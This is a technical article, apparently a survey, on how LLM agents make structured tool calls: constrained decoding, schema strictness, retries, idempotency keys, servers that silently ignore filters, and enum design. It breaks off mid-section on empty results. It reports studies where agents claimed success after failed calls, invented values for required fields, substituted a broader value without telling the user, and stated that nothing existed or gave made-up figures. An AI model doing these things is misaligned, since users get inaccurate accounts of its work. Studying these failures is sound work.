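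Take a cut-down tool with one required field, `employment`, whose enum lists `current` and `past`. The user asks for former directors. If the format allows no spaces and the tokens are conveniently large, generation runs like this:

| Text so far | What the grammar expects | Allowed tokens | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Start of the object | `{"` | `{"` |
| `{"` | The field name | `employment` | `employment` |
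| `{"employment` | Start of the value | `":"` | `":"` |
| `{"employment":"` | A value from the enum | `current`, `past` | `past` |
| `{"employment":"past` | End of the object | `"}` | `"}` |
| `{"employment":"past"}` | Nothing more | End of output | End of output |

The model has a real choice only in the fourth row. Suppose it gives `former` a probability of 60%, `past` 25%, `current` 5% and everything else 10%. The mask sets the probability of every illegal token to zero and rescales the rest. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token *i* is

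*p′<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>*j*∈*A*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*

This gives `past` a probability of 0.25 / 0.30, or 83%, and `current` 17%. Without the mask, the model would probably have written `former`, which the validator would have rejected.

The mask can also push a model into a wrong value, because it checks only one token at a time. Suppose another provider's enum for job levels contains `vp` and `vice_chair`, and the model would otherwise write `vice_president`. The mask allows the token `vice` because `vice_chair` starts with it, but after that the grammar allows only `_chair`. The finished call is valid but searches for people at the wrong job level.

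In the original people-search schema, `seniority` is a plain string, so the mask allows almost any text between the quotation marks. A stricter schema could require two numbers separated by a comma for `employees_range`, which would rule out `51-200` but still accept `501,1000`. Constrained decoding can guarantee the form of a finished call, but not that its values are the ones the user wants. It also can't complete a call that the length limit cuts off.

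### What strict modes promise

The main providers offer constrained decoding as a strict mode, which a developer turns on in a tool's definition. OpenAI's earlier JSON mode aimed at valid JSON but, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), did not guarantee a particular schema, as the newer feature does. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* says developers need not worry about missing required keys or invalid enum values. For function calls, OpenAI limits the guarantee to supported models and to schemas that use a supported subset of JSON Schema.

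Anthropic's *Structured outputs* dates the public beta of its version to November 2025. With strict tool use, tool inputs are now guaranteed to match the schema, provided the schema uses only supported features (Anthropic, *Strict tool use*). This prevents errors such as passing the string `"2"` instead of the number 2 (Google Cloud, *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*).

A developer can also force the model to make a call. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that combining strict mode with a forced tool choice guarantees that a call happens and that its inputs follow the schema. This suits a program that always needs a structured result, but it is riskier in a conversation because the model can't first ask the manager which job level to search for.

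AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* describes a streaming option that gains speed by delivering arguments as Claude writes them, without validating the JSON, and warns developers to expect invalid or partial input.

### What the constraint can cost

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested whether a schema changes the answers of small models. The main experiment used three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights. Each worked on 1,000 short problems, including arithmetic and logic, in five output formats, for a total of 15,000 outputs. The central comparison was between asking for JSON in the prompt and enforcing a schema during decoding.

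| Outcome | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Output fits the schema | 61.5% | 100% |
| Answer is correct | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer is correct and software can use it | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Output fits the schema but is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Ray defines the constraint tax as the accuracy lost when the schema is enforced, or zero if accuracy improves. Here the tax on answers was 8.7 percentage points. For a program that reads the output, the loss was only one point, because many of the extra correct answers produced without enforcement were in JSON the program could not use. The more serious change was that nearly all the errors looked valid with enforcement, whereas without it 38.5% of outputs were visibly malformed and a parser could reject them.

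Accuracy fell much more in a second test, on calendar bookings. Qwen2.5-1.5B handled 200 requests in each format, and every output fitted the schema. But the share of correct bookings dropped from 91.5% when the prompt requested JSON to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. For example, a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute one.

Ray's explanation is that a small model has little capacity for solving a problem and formatting the answer at the same time. This explanation fits the arithmetic results better than the calendar results. The calendar requests stated each value outright, so the model only had to copy them. All 104 calendar failures under the enforced schema included a wrong duration, and only two also had a wrong topic. A fault in how the decoder handled the duration seems at least as likely as a general loss of ability.

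The effect also varied by model. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate with the schema enforced, while Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 15 points on the main problems. In a smaller study, 40.7% of answers were correct when models solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start.

Ray tested no models above 3 billion weights. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tests somewhat larger ones on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test that compares calls with expected answers. Its Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5. Enforcing the schema did not lower accuracy in these cases, but Qwen3-8B's gain in accuracy was only about a third of its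 gain in valid calls.

Writing calls in JSON may make models less accurate, even when the format isn't enforced. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) reports that letting ten models write their calls in ordinary language raised their average accuracy in choosing tools from 69.1% to 87.5%. The gain was larger for open-weight models than for closed ones. Newer models have had much more training on structured calls, so the difference between formats may have narrowed. A developer can measure this difference, and any accuracy lost to enforcing the format, by running the same requests through both formats and comparing the arguments.

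### Repairing a rejected call

When a validator rejects a call, the model can often correct it if the error message is specific. If the people search rejects the value `51-200`, the message "Invalid request" gives the model almost no information. A useful message includes the field name, the value received, the rule and a legal example. It should also make clear whether any part of the operation took place.

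In MCP, a message like this belongs in a tool execution error, which the model is more likely to see than a protocol error:

```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "employees_range: received '51-200'. Expected minimum,maximum, for example '51,200'. The search did not run. Correct this field and call again."
    }
  ]
}
```

Zhe and colleagues built a two-stage repair process. Their validator checks required fields, types and enums, and lists any problems. Ordinary code first tries simple fixes, such as removing an unexpected field. If that fails, a language model rewrites the arguments using the schema and the list of problems. The validator checks each repaired call again, and the system allows five repairs per task.

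With this system, Qwen2.5-7B completed 49.5% of solvable tasks on a standard tool-use test, compared with 12.2% using the better of two older methods. Much of that gain may come from another part of the system, which shows the model only the tools it needs at each stage. Removing either part reduced the score.

*Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a long list of tools into groups and asks the model for a call from each group. The system discards calls with unknown names, wrong fields or wrong types, then asks the model to choose again from the remaining tools. With 20 tools to choose from, the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29% to 55%. As with the previous system, part of the benefit comes from a shorter list of tools.

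Repair attempts need a limit because repeated failures tend to share a cause. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 94% of the time. But if the model misunderstands the format, it may make the same mistake three times. Shao and colleagues found that 26 of the 40 applications they studied had no adequate check for progress and could keep repeating an action that changed nothing. A simple safeguard is to stop when the same call produces the same error twice.

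A retried call can pass validation and still be wrong. If the validator rejects `"employment": "former"`, the model could pass on the second attempt by sending `past`, sending `current` or leaving the field out, but only `past` matches the user's request.

### Which errors are worth retrying

A call with a malformed argument will fail again however long the application waits before retrying, but an overloaded server may recover in seconds. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) lists recovery actions for common errors. The table summarises some of them and adds who can usually act.

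| Error | Response | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| 400, bad request | Correct the arguments and send a new call | The model |
| 401 or 403, invalid key or no permission | Stop and report the problem | The developer or an administrator |
| 404, not found | Check the request, then try another tool | The model |
| 500, server error | Retry with increasing waits, and stop after three or four attempts | Application code |
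| 503, service unavailable | Wait for the time the server specifies, or use increasing waits | Application code |
| Timeout | Retry with increasing waits | Application code, if repeating the call is safe |

An application that waits longer before each retry usually uses exponential backoff, waiting one second, then two, then four. Adding a small random delay stops thousands of clients from retrying at the same moment. The model does not need to take part, because the arguments stay the same and each extra turn would take time and cost money.

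Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. If the HTTP library, a gateway and the agent loop each allow three attempts, one request can reach a failing server 27 times. It is better to handle temporary errors in one layer and switch off retries in the others.

These rules also depend on accurate error codes. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines companies that host open-weight models and lists incorrect status codes and empty error bodies among the ways a nominally compatible service can fail. If a host reports a bad argument as a 500, the application will send the same faulty request several times before it stops.

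### Timeouts and double bookings

A timeout means the application stopped waiting for a reply. Suppose the assistant sends the request to book a call with Ana Ferreira and gets no reply for 30 seconds. The request may never have reached the server, the server may still be processing it, or the server may have made the booking and sent a confirmation that got lost. The application gets the same timeout in all three cases.

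For a search, the difference hardly matters, because running it twice does no harm. For a booking, a retry could send Ana two invitations, while giving up could leave her with none. The type of timeout sometimes shows whether a retry is safe. If the application never connected, the server can't have received the request, but if it connected and got no reply, the booking may exist. Vuddanti and colleagues tell agents to distinguish these two types, but they also describe timeouts as usually temporary and worth retrying, which is good advice for searches but risky for bookings.

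An idempotency key removes most of the risk. It is a unique label for one intended action, and it works like this:

1. The application creates a random key for the booking and saves it.
2. It sends the key with the request, often in an HTTP header.
3. The server makes the booking and stores the key together with its response.
4. If the application hears nothing, it sends the same request with the same key.
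5. The server recognises the key and returns the stored response without making a second booking.

```http
POST /v1/calls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.people-search.example
Idempotency-Key: 7f3c9a52-booking
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "person_id": "prs_48213",
  "topic": "the renewal",
  "start": "2027-01-08T20:00:00Z",
  "duration_seconds": 1800
}
```

If the first request never arrived, the server has no record of the key and makes the booking as usual. If the first request is still running, the server should delay the second or temporarily reject it. It should also reject a request that reuses a key with different details, since that suggests a mistake in the application.

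The API provider has to build this feature. A server that does not support the header may ignore it, and then a retry is as dangerous as before. Servers also delete keys after a while, so a retry the next day may count as a new booking.

If the application passes the timeout back to the model, the model may write a second `book_call` with the same arguments. Software that creates a new idempotency key for every tool call will then treat the second call as a new booking. The application therefore has to tie the key to the user's request rather than to the individual call. For example, it can save unfinished bookings and compare each new call with them before creating a key.

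When an API has no idempotency keys, the assistant can look up Ana's bookings before retrying. That works if the first request has finished, but a slow request could still create the booking just after the check. If the result is still unclear, the assistant should say it does not know whether the booking went through.

### Training a model to recover

Vuddanti and colleagues also trained models to handle tool failures. They inserted errors such as timeouts and server faults into recorded tasks and had GPT-5 write recoveries, which gave them more than 50,000 training examples. When the trained agent encounters an error, it also looks up the most similar case in a list of more than 55 failures and follows the recovery action listed for it.

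After training, the Gemma-3 12B agent recovered from 89.68% of failures, up from 23.75% (the paper's abstract also gives the higher figure as 89.86%). It acted as if it had succeeded after 17% of failures, down from 71%. It also took more steps, about 3.2 per task compared with 2.1.

The paper's other results help separate the effect of training from the effect of the list. The table gives recovery rates for all four models. CRITIC is a comparison method in which a second model checks for errors after each call and can choose from prepared recovery actions. In this experiment, the second model had access to those actions 70% of the time.

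| Model | Original model | Trained, without the list | CRITIC | Trained, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 63.4% | 79.8% |

Training alone helped every model substantially. But CRITIC, with partial access to prepared actions, beat the trained model without the written list of errors and responses in all four cases. Such a list is therefore a promising first step for a developer who can't retrain a model. The researchers did not test the original models with the same list, so its effect without training is uncertain.

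GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, using guidelines that described the expected recovery for each error. The scores measure how well agents followed those strategies in a simulation, and real APIs may be less predictable. The evidence on unfamiliar errors is weaker than it appears, because nearly all the recovery and success rates the text gives for them are identical to those in the main results. The simulation also had no real calendar, so an agent that repeated a booking after a timeout could be scored as recovering successfully, even if the same retry would have sent duplicate invitations in practice.

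## Valid calls that the server misreads or partly ignores

A rejected call at least produces an error that someone can act on. Li and colleagues sent one commercial people-search service four well-formed calls that differed only in two filters. Every response had status 200 and no error field.

| `seniority` | `employees_range` | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
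| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The provider calls this job level `vp`. The server filtered for the literal value `vice_president`, matched nobody and returned zero records. It can't have ignored the filter, because a search across all job levels would have returned at least 28,417 records.

The hyphen in `51-200` had the opposite effect. The search returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter, so the server must have discarded the filter. The correctly written search found only 28,417, so about 82% of the longer list does not fit the request. A careful user might be suspicious of a search that finds zero vice presidents, but 160,884 looks plausible.

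### Four kinds of silent failure

Li and colleagues define four silent failures:

- **Silent empty:** the server does not recognise a value and returns no records, as with `vice_president`.
- **Silent drop:** the server ignores a filter and returns results as if the caller had not sent it, as with `51-200`.
- **Silent coercion:** the server reads the value as something else and filters on that. For example, a server might take `51-200` to mean 51 or more.
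- **Semantic downgrade:** the model replaces what the user asked for with the nearest thing the documented values can express, and does not say so.

The example of a semantic downgrade comes from a car-listing service. Its documentation describes one field as "Vehicle condition: used or new." The server also accepts `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars, which are used cars sold with an inspection and a warranty. When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts. The server processed the value correctly and returned 21 plausible listings, so nothing in the response indicated a problem. The search was too broad, but this could only be detected by comparing it with the user's request.

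### Some servers ignore filters on purpose

A server that ignores part of a request may be following a standard. HL7, a health data standards organisation, publishes FHIR, a standard for exchanging medical records. Under FHIR Release 4, which a newer version has replaced, servers should generally ignore search parameters they don't know or support. One reason is that software between the client and the server may add its own parameters, and a strict server would then reject the request because of a parameter the client didn't include.

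FHIR also gives clients two ways to detect ignored parameters. The client can send the header `Prefer: handling=strict` to request an error for any unknown parameter, although servers do not have to comply. It can also read the "self" link in the response, a web address that shows which parameters the server used. If the people-search service returned such a link, an application could see that `employees_range` was missing from it.

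The same standard treats bad values differently from unknown parameter names. A badly formatted value should produce an error, while an unknown code should produce an empty result, perhaps with a warning in the payload. By those rules, returning zero results for `vice_president` is correct, but `51-200` should produce an error instead of being ignored. A server can therefore work as designed and still return an empty result with no warning.

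Ignored filters are also common outside health care. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs directly, with two or three plausible but wrong filter names for each. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a 200 status code. The other five returned an error. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of molecules, which returned a count of 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. For the nature database iNaturalist, the count was less than twice the correct one, which would be much harder to spot.

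Three APIs, including GitHub's search, also ignored a correctly named filter when its value contained a typo, such as a mistyped date. When the researchers asked for more records per page than an API allowed, 6 of the 14 APIs they could test returned a shorter page without an error. An agent that counts the records on that page would report too few.

These tests show how servers respond to mistakes that the researchers chose. They do not show how often models make them.

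### A probe for ignored filters

Comparing several responses can often show whether the server ignored a filter, which a single response can't. Li and colleagues automated the comparison, which they credit to earlier work on testing web APIs. For each parameter, their probe sends the same call without the parameter, with a valid value, and with an altered value. It reduces each response to a signature of the number of results and the identities of the first five records.

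```text
C = signature of the base call (sent twice)
A = signature of the base call plus a valid value
B = signature of the base call plus an altered value

The procedure skips an endpoint if C is empty or the two base calls disagree. It skips a parameter if the server rejects the valid value or if A = C.

If the altered call is rejected:  honest error
Otherwise, if B = A:              understood correctly
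Otherwise, if B is empty:         silent empty
Otherwise, if B = C:              silent drop
Otherwise:                        silent coercion
```

For the size filter, the search for `vp` alone (C) returns 160,884 records, and adding the value `51,200` (A) reduces that to 28,417. The altered value `51-200` (B) returns 160,884 again, the same as C, so this counts as a silent drop.

The alterations imitate mistakes a language model might make, such as synonyms (`english` for `en`), capital letters (`VP`), different separators (`c-suite` for `c_suite`), numbers outside the allowed range and misspelled parameter names. The researchers used live servers because a simulator built from an API's documentation would not reproduce undocumented behaviour.

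The rules for skipping matter because ordinary variation can look like a failure. One base call returned 3,216,043 records and then 3,216,042 two calls later, so the probe allows a small tolerance for each endpoint. Another service responded to too many requests with a 400 (bad request) instead of the usual 429, so the researchers slowed down and repeated every rejected call, since a real rejection should happen again. They also dropped 37 results from five endpoints whose base calls did not give repeatable results. The probe had classified 17 of these as silent coercion, which suggests this verdict is the easiest to confuse with noise.

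When A equals C, the valid value makes no difference. Every record may already match it, or the server may always ignore the parameter. The probe can't distinguish these two explanations, so skipping the parameter may miss some of the worst cases. A large base result makes them easier to distinguish. The researchers checked 19 free-text parameters for this problem. Nine appeared to have no effect, but only two cases were conclusive, both in searches with more than 246 million records.

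Dip and colleagues describe a shorter test called a value swap. It repeats the search with a different filter value and flags the filter if the record count stays the same. The test caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in their sample. It can raise a false alarm when two values have the same number of records, or miss an ignored filter if the total changes between the two calls. Neither test detects a semantic downgrade, because the server applies `used` correctly.

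### What schemas leave out

The probe needs live calls, but a developer can look for risky parameters without making any. Li and colleagues audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public OpenAPI documents. Only 7.5% had an enum, and only 15.2% had any constraint that software could check, such as an enum, a pattern, a format or a numerical limit. 29.4% of the parameters had no description.

Some of the remaining 84.8% are harmless, because a field for a person's name or a search phrase has no list of legal values to declare. A better sign of trouble is a rule that appears in the description but not in the schema. The audit found a list of values described this way for 0.3% of parameters, a format for 1.6% and a numerical limit for 0.5%. Still, 40.1% of the documents contained at least one such rule. The search was deliberately conservative, and it could not find rules that nobody had written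 down.

Li and colleagues ran the same audit on 1,966 parameters from Monid, a gateway that gives customers access to many companies' APIs through one account. They found that 2.4% of these parameters had a list of values only in the description, eight times the rate in public schemas. They suggest that software generates many public schemas from source code and copies the enums across, whereas people write descriptions for AI agents by hand. If so, tools written for agents may have this problem more often than older APIs.

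They then ran the probe on live services from 27 vendors, all reached through Monid. After the exclusions, 219 altered calls covering 71 parameters remained. The servers interpreted 47 of the altered values correctly. For the other 172, results differed sharply depending on where the rule was written.

| Where the rule appears | Honest error | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| In the schema, in a form software can check | 111 | 0 |
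| Only in the description | 17 | 44 |

This result is better evidence about validators than about the vendors' servers. Monid checks every call against the schema before passing it on, and its validator produced 110 of the 111 honest errors in the top row, so those 110 calls never reached a vendor. Once a rule is in the schema and a validator enforces it, a perfect score is almost guaranteed. Without the gateway, some vendors might have ignored the same bad values.

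The bottom row is more informative about the servers because Monid's validator had no rule to apply and let the calls through. Of those 61 calls, 44 failed silently at the vendor. The failures were spread unevenly across vendors. Three vendors account for 35 of the 64 silent failures in the paper's breakdown by vendor, which counts somewhat more cases than the main result. Altered values for the same parameter also tend to have the same outcome, so the 61 cases provide less information than 61 unrelated tests would.

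The gateway's error messages were also more useful than the vendors'. All 113 of its rejections named the parameter and listed the legal values, for example `expected one of "1-10" | "11-50"` and so on. All 14 vendor rejections contained only `Invalid input: HTTP 400`. Different companies rarely use identical wording, so Monid may have replaced the vendors' messages with its own.

### Twelve models and one missing list

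To test whether models run into these problems on ordinary tasks, Li and colleagues gave 12 models from eight families a search tool and requests such as "Find engineers at US companies." The tool used a people-search endpoint with a different set of job levels. This endpoint labels vice presidents `executive`, and a search for `vp` returns no results and no error, so knowing one provider's vocabulary doesn't tell a model which terms another provider accepts.

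The published schema declared all three parameters in the experiment as plain strings. The descriptions for job level and email status listed the legal values, but the one for department read "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The researchers tried words one at a time and found that the server accepted at least 18 departments. It accepted `hr` and `it` but returned zero results for `human_resources`, `engineering` and `security`.

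| How the description gave the values | Silent failures, published schema | Silent failures, values in an enum |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 88 of 88 | 0 of 89 |
| Written out | 9 of 178 | 1 of 176 |

When the values were listed, models usually matched them to the user's words. A request for "verified" email addresses became `valid` in 23 of 23 attempts, and "vice presidents" became `executive` in 20 of 22. When only one example was given, every model invented a department that the server did not recognise. No model did noticeably better than the others, and none of the searches that returned zero results succeeded when retried with synonyms.

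The repair adds a list to the schema. In simplified form, with six of the 18 values, the change looks like this:

```json
{
  "before": {
    "type": "string",
    "description": "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'."
  },
  "after": {
    "type": "string",
    "enum": ["executive", "hr", "it", "legal", "marketing", "support"],
    "description": "Person department(s)."
  }
}
```

When the models were given the allowed values as enums, only 3 of 395 calls contained an unlisted value, so the models rarely needed a validator to catch such mistakes.

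The comparison between the two schemas is strong evidence, since nothing else changed. The difference between one example and a full list is weaker evidence, because the one-example result comes from a single parameter. The researchers also chose tasks where the obvious word would fail, unlike a request for marketing staff, where a model would send `marketing` and the server would accept it. The 88 failures show that a better model did not solve this problem, but they don't measure how often an "e.g." in a description leads to a failed search.

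### When an enum is unnecessary or makes things worse

The same 12 models made 355 calls to two other services, and none caused a silent empty. One service had a language field with no documented values, and a full language name there would have returned nothing. All the models sent codes such as `en`, `es` and `fr`, which come from a public standard they already knew. A developer can reasonably leave a field like this as it is.

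The other service, the car-listing site, had a description that read like a complete list, so the models used only the values in it. This prevented empty results but led to the semantic downgrade from "certified pre-owned" to "used". Across both services, downgrades occurred in 23 of 179 calls with the published schemas and in none of 176 calls with the values in enums.

An enum works only if it lists every value the server accepts. A developer who copied "used or new" into one would make the downgrade permanent, because the validator would then reject `cpo`. Even a complete enum may have no value that fits the request. The department list has no entry for engineering, so a model asked for engineers has to pick something like `it`, which would include help-desk staff and leave out civil engineers. Such a call would still count as a success in the figure of 0 failures in 89 attempts, because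 the server recognised the value.

A required enum can also push a model to answer when it should not. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave 13 models a social-media post that showed the number of replies but none of their text, then asked about the public reaction. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of attempts when it had to answer in prose, but in every attempt when it had to fill in a form with a required list of sentiments. Nine other models also made one up every time they had to fill in the form.

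Adding "insufficient evidence" to the legal values cut GPT-5.5's rate of made-up answers to 0%, but the nine open-weight models still made up an answer in 60% to 100% of attempts. The type of field also mattered. In a related test with support tickets whose calls had no transcript, GPT-5.5 invented a value for a required sentiment enum in 20 of 20 cases, but in a free-text field for a customer quote, it wrote that no quote was available.

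Usman tested forms that describe a document, so the percentages may not apply to search filters. The risk is similar, though, for a required filter such as `seniority` when the sales manager hasn't mentioned a job level. The simplest solution is to make the field optional. A value such as `any` can also work if the server supports it. In Li and colleagues' study, one car service accepts `any`, but another returns zero cars for it.

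### Fields the model should not fill

The 12-model experiment used a tool with three parameters because the full version, with 20, had caused a different problem. Some models filled in fields whose values they could not know, such as the pagination cursor, a code from the server that marks where the next page of results begins. Two models did this in every call, while five never did. One model put `"*"` in every field, apparently as a wildcard, although that symbol was not in the documentation.

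In 751 calls with the full schema, models filled an average of 5.4 parameters for tasks that needed three, and one call had 17. When the researchers cut the schema to the three relevant fields, the average fell to 3.0. Each unnecessary value gives the server another chance to misread the request. An invented cursor may cause a visible error, but an invented filter would shorten the list of results without one.

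Developers can remove a field from the schema the model sees while keeping it in the API. OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for values the application already has. If the user has selected an order on screen, for example, the application can supply the order number itself. In the people search, ordinary code could handle the cursor, page size and sort order, and the model would choose only the filters that come from the manager's question.

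### How far the results apply

The live tests covered read-only services that cost at most two cents a call and for which the researchers could construct a valid request. Valid requests were easier to construct for parameters with an enum or an example, so the sample may be unrepresentative on the feature the study compares. The experiments with models covered only three vendors.

All four researchers list Monid as an affiliation. They disclose this and argue that the findings are unflattering to the vendors rather than favourable to the gateway. But the results are still good publicity for the gateway, which caught every error it could check and gave better messages than the vendors did. The audit of public documents does not depend on Monid, and Dip and colleagues found ignored filters without using any gateway. The behaviour is therefore well established, though the rate of 44 in 61 applies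 only to this sample. The researchers released their data, and the study cost less than $8 in fees, so a team could afford to repeat it on the APIs it uses.

### Defects in tool documentation

A list of legal values is only one of the things that documentation can leave out. Huang (2026), in *SPRING-5*, built 20 tools and 344 tasks to study a wider range. Each tool has a working backend, an answer key and two descriptions. The honest description states the rule the caller needs, while the degraded one has a single planted defect. The defects fall into four groups:

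| Missing or unclear information | Tools | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| What the output means | 9 | The total leaves out companies with no recorded headcount |
| How parameters depend on each other | 5 | A size filter works only if the caller also sets a country |
| How to write a value | 4 | A range needs a comma |
| What the tool will accept | 2 | A search can cover at most 90 days |

In the largest group of cases, the server may do exactly what the call requests, but the model misinterprets the result, which a list of legal inputs would not prevent.

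One real example is the order-lookup tool in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Its description warns that order numbers begin with a `#`, a detail that someone tidying the text could easily cut as minor. With the warning in place, the model used the minimum number of calls. When Huang deleted the warning and its example, the tool's cost index, a measure of wasted calls and wrong answers, rose to 17.4 times the ideal.

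Huang counted a wrong answer as silent if the session contained no rejected call, refusal or retry. GPT-5.6 Luna, working at low reasoning effort from the degraded descriptions, gave 1,597 wrong answers in 2,644 sessions, and 857 of those answers (54%) were silent. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol gave 303 wrong answers, of which 153 (50%) were silent. Monitoring only for errors and repeated calls would have missed about half of each model's wrong answers.

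It was hard to predict which tools would fail silently. Six tools that Huang had designed to fail silently often produced refusals or errors instead, while four with other kinds of defect had mostly silent failures. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a particular type of defect will produce an error.

### Repairing a description

Huang also compared methods that use a language model to rewrite the degraded descriptions. The comparison uses the cost index, which works as follows. A task with a correct answer costs the number of calls the agent made, and a task with a wrong answer costs 25 calls, the maximum allowed. The index is the total divided by the number of calls an ideal solver would need:

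*I* = charged calls / ideal calls

A perfect agent scores 1. Suppose ten tasks need one call each, and the agent gets four right with one call each and the other six wrong. Each wrong answer counts as 25 calls, so the total is 4 + 6 × 25 = 154 calls, and the index is 154 / 10 = 15.4. Wrong answers account for nearly all of this, as they do in the real results, so the index mainly measures how many tasks the agent gets right.

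The share of the gap that a repair closes is

(*I*<sub>degraded</sub> − *I*<sub>repaired</sub>) / (*I*<sub>degraded</sub> − 1)

In one run, the index fell from 13.35 with the degraded descriptions to 9.16 with the repaired ones, which closed about 34% of the gap. The table shows the main comparison, which used GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Repair method | What it reads | Gap closed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
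| EASYTOOL | The schema | 1% | −10% to 12% |
| DRAFT | Results of its own test calls | 10% | −1% to 26% |
| Continuous updating | One record of an agent's session at a time | 13% | −3% to 33% |
| Single rewrite | All the training sessions at once | 33% | 14% to 55% |
| Rewrite with labels | All the sessions, plus which answers were correct | 58% | 35% to 80% |

The EASYTOOL and DRAFT scores here come from Huang's own versions of those published methods, so they don't test the originals. The order of the three weakest methods in the table means little, because their intervals include zero and overlap heavily, and repeated runs with the same text varied a good deal.

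The near-zero result for the schema-only method makes sense, because the record of a failed session might reveal an undocumented rule, such as that a range needs a comma, but rereading the schema will not. The single rewrite's lead over continuous updating seems to come mostly from using more sessions, 172 compared with 24. In a separate run with only 20 sessions, the single rewrite closed 14% of the gap, close to the 11% for continuous updating. With 60 sessions, it closed 25%.

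Correct answers helped even more, but a live system usually doesn't have them. The honest descriptions, written by someone who knew the rules, closed about 98% of the gap. If the API's developers are available, asking them for the missing rule is likely to work better than any of the automatic methods.

Rewriting one tool's description can also lead an agent to call a different tool. One automatic repair correctly added that a search tool accepted only regions the user had permission to see. When the agent also had a similar tool for checking permissions, the new wording sometimes led it to call the permissions tool instead. This happened in at most 11 of about 400 calls in any run. It never happened with the degraded or honest descriptions in 2,064 sessions with several tools available. Testing a new description with the agent's full set of tools would catch such mistakes.

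### What planted defects can show

Planting a defect in the description makes the cause of failures clear. The backend and tasks stay the same, and the agent succeeds with the complete description, so the missing text must account for most of the difference. Planting the defect also gives every task a known answer, which researchers need to count silent failures.

But it can't show how common these defects are, or what share of wrong answers in ordinary use are silent. Huang selected the 20 tools from 100 candidates and favoured unusual rules that would fail without an error. A random sample of real tools might have a silent share well below or above 54%. The effects also depend on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the tasks for four of the tools almost perfectly from the degraded descriptions, so those tools can no longer be used to measure how documentation affects a model of that strength.

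There is better evidence that the types of defect are realistic. Huang cites a study of 5,334 parameters with usage rules in programming libraries. For 86.2% of them, the rule appeared only in the code. Li and colleagues' search for rules in API descriptions would miss all such rules. Huang also examined 121 queries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard that neither GPT-5.6 model could answer from the original documentation. In 50 of them, the description recommended a value that the field's type did not allow. For example, the description for a music search gave `dontcare` as the value for including songs from any year, but the field accepted only whole numbers. Leaving the field out would have worked, but the description did not mention that, and the models sent an invented year or a zero.

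When Huang tested seven τ-bench tools with their original descriptions, the agent made the ideal number of calls on all seven, so the descriptions needed no repair.

Dip and colleagues tested models on the real servers of nine public APIs after changing one filter name in each API's documentation to a name the server was known to ignore. Seven open-weight models answered 92.1% of the questions correctly with the right documentation. With the altered version, they answered 3.5% correctly and gave a wrong count 89.8% of the time. Three GPT-5.6 models did better but still gave a wrong count in 57.8% of their attempts.

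## Empty results and the fallbacks that follow

Suppose the model sends `vice_president` in the people search, and the server replies with status 200 and this payload:

```json
{"total": 0, "people": []}
```

When an API returns an empty list, the model can repeat the call, change the query, try another source or answer the user. The right choice depends on why the list is empty, but the payload doesn't include the reason.

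### What an empty result can mean

| Cause | Example from the people search | Would the same call work later? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing matches | The database has no current vice presidents at companies of that size | Only if the data change |
| Unrecognised value | The server's term for this job level is `vp` | No |
| Wrong source | The manager wants hospital staff, but the database covers technology companies | No |
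| Limited access | The account's plan hides senior staff, and the server leaves them out of the total | Not until the plan changes |
| Service failure | The database timed out, and the tool's code passed on an empty list | Probably |

"No such vice presidents exist" fits only the first row, and even there it is true only of this database.

In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) proposes that software label each piece of evidence an agent needs as found, an empty match, a failed lookup or out of date. An empty match then counts as proof of absence only if the source's coverage is good enough to support that conclusion. These labels would separate the last row from the others, because the tool's code can detect a failed lookup, but they would not separate the first two rows from each other, because the server reports an ordinary search with no matches in both cases.

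A single empty field can also be misleading. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, found that the API of BiGG Models, a biology database, returned null for the organism of one of its models, although the database's website showed it. An agent could easily report that organism as unknown.

### What agents did with zero records

Li and colleagues ran 192 complete agent loops to see what models would tell users. In each loop, a model could take up to four turns before answering a question such as how many people work in engineering roles at US companies. Of the loops, 94 ended on a response with no records.

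| Outcome in the 94 loops | Share |
|---|---|
| The model retried before answering | 12% (11 loops) |
| A retry recovered the missing records | 0% |
| The answer said that nothing existed | 41% |
| The answer said so without any hedge | 28% (26 loops) |
| The answer gave an invented figure | 12% |

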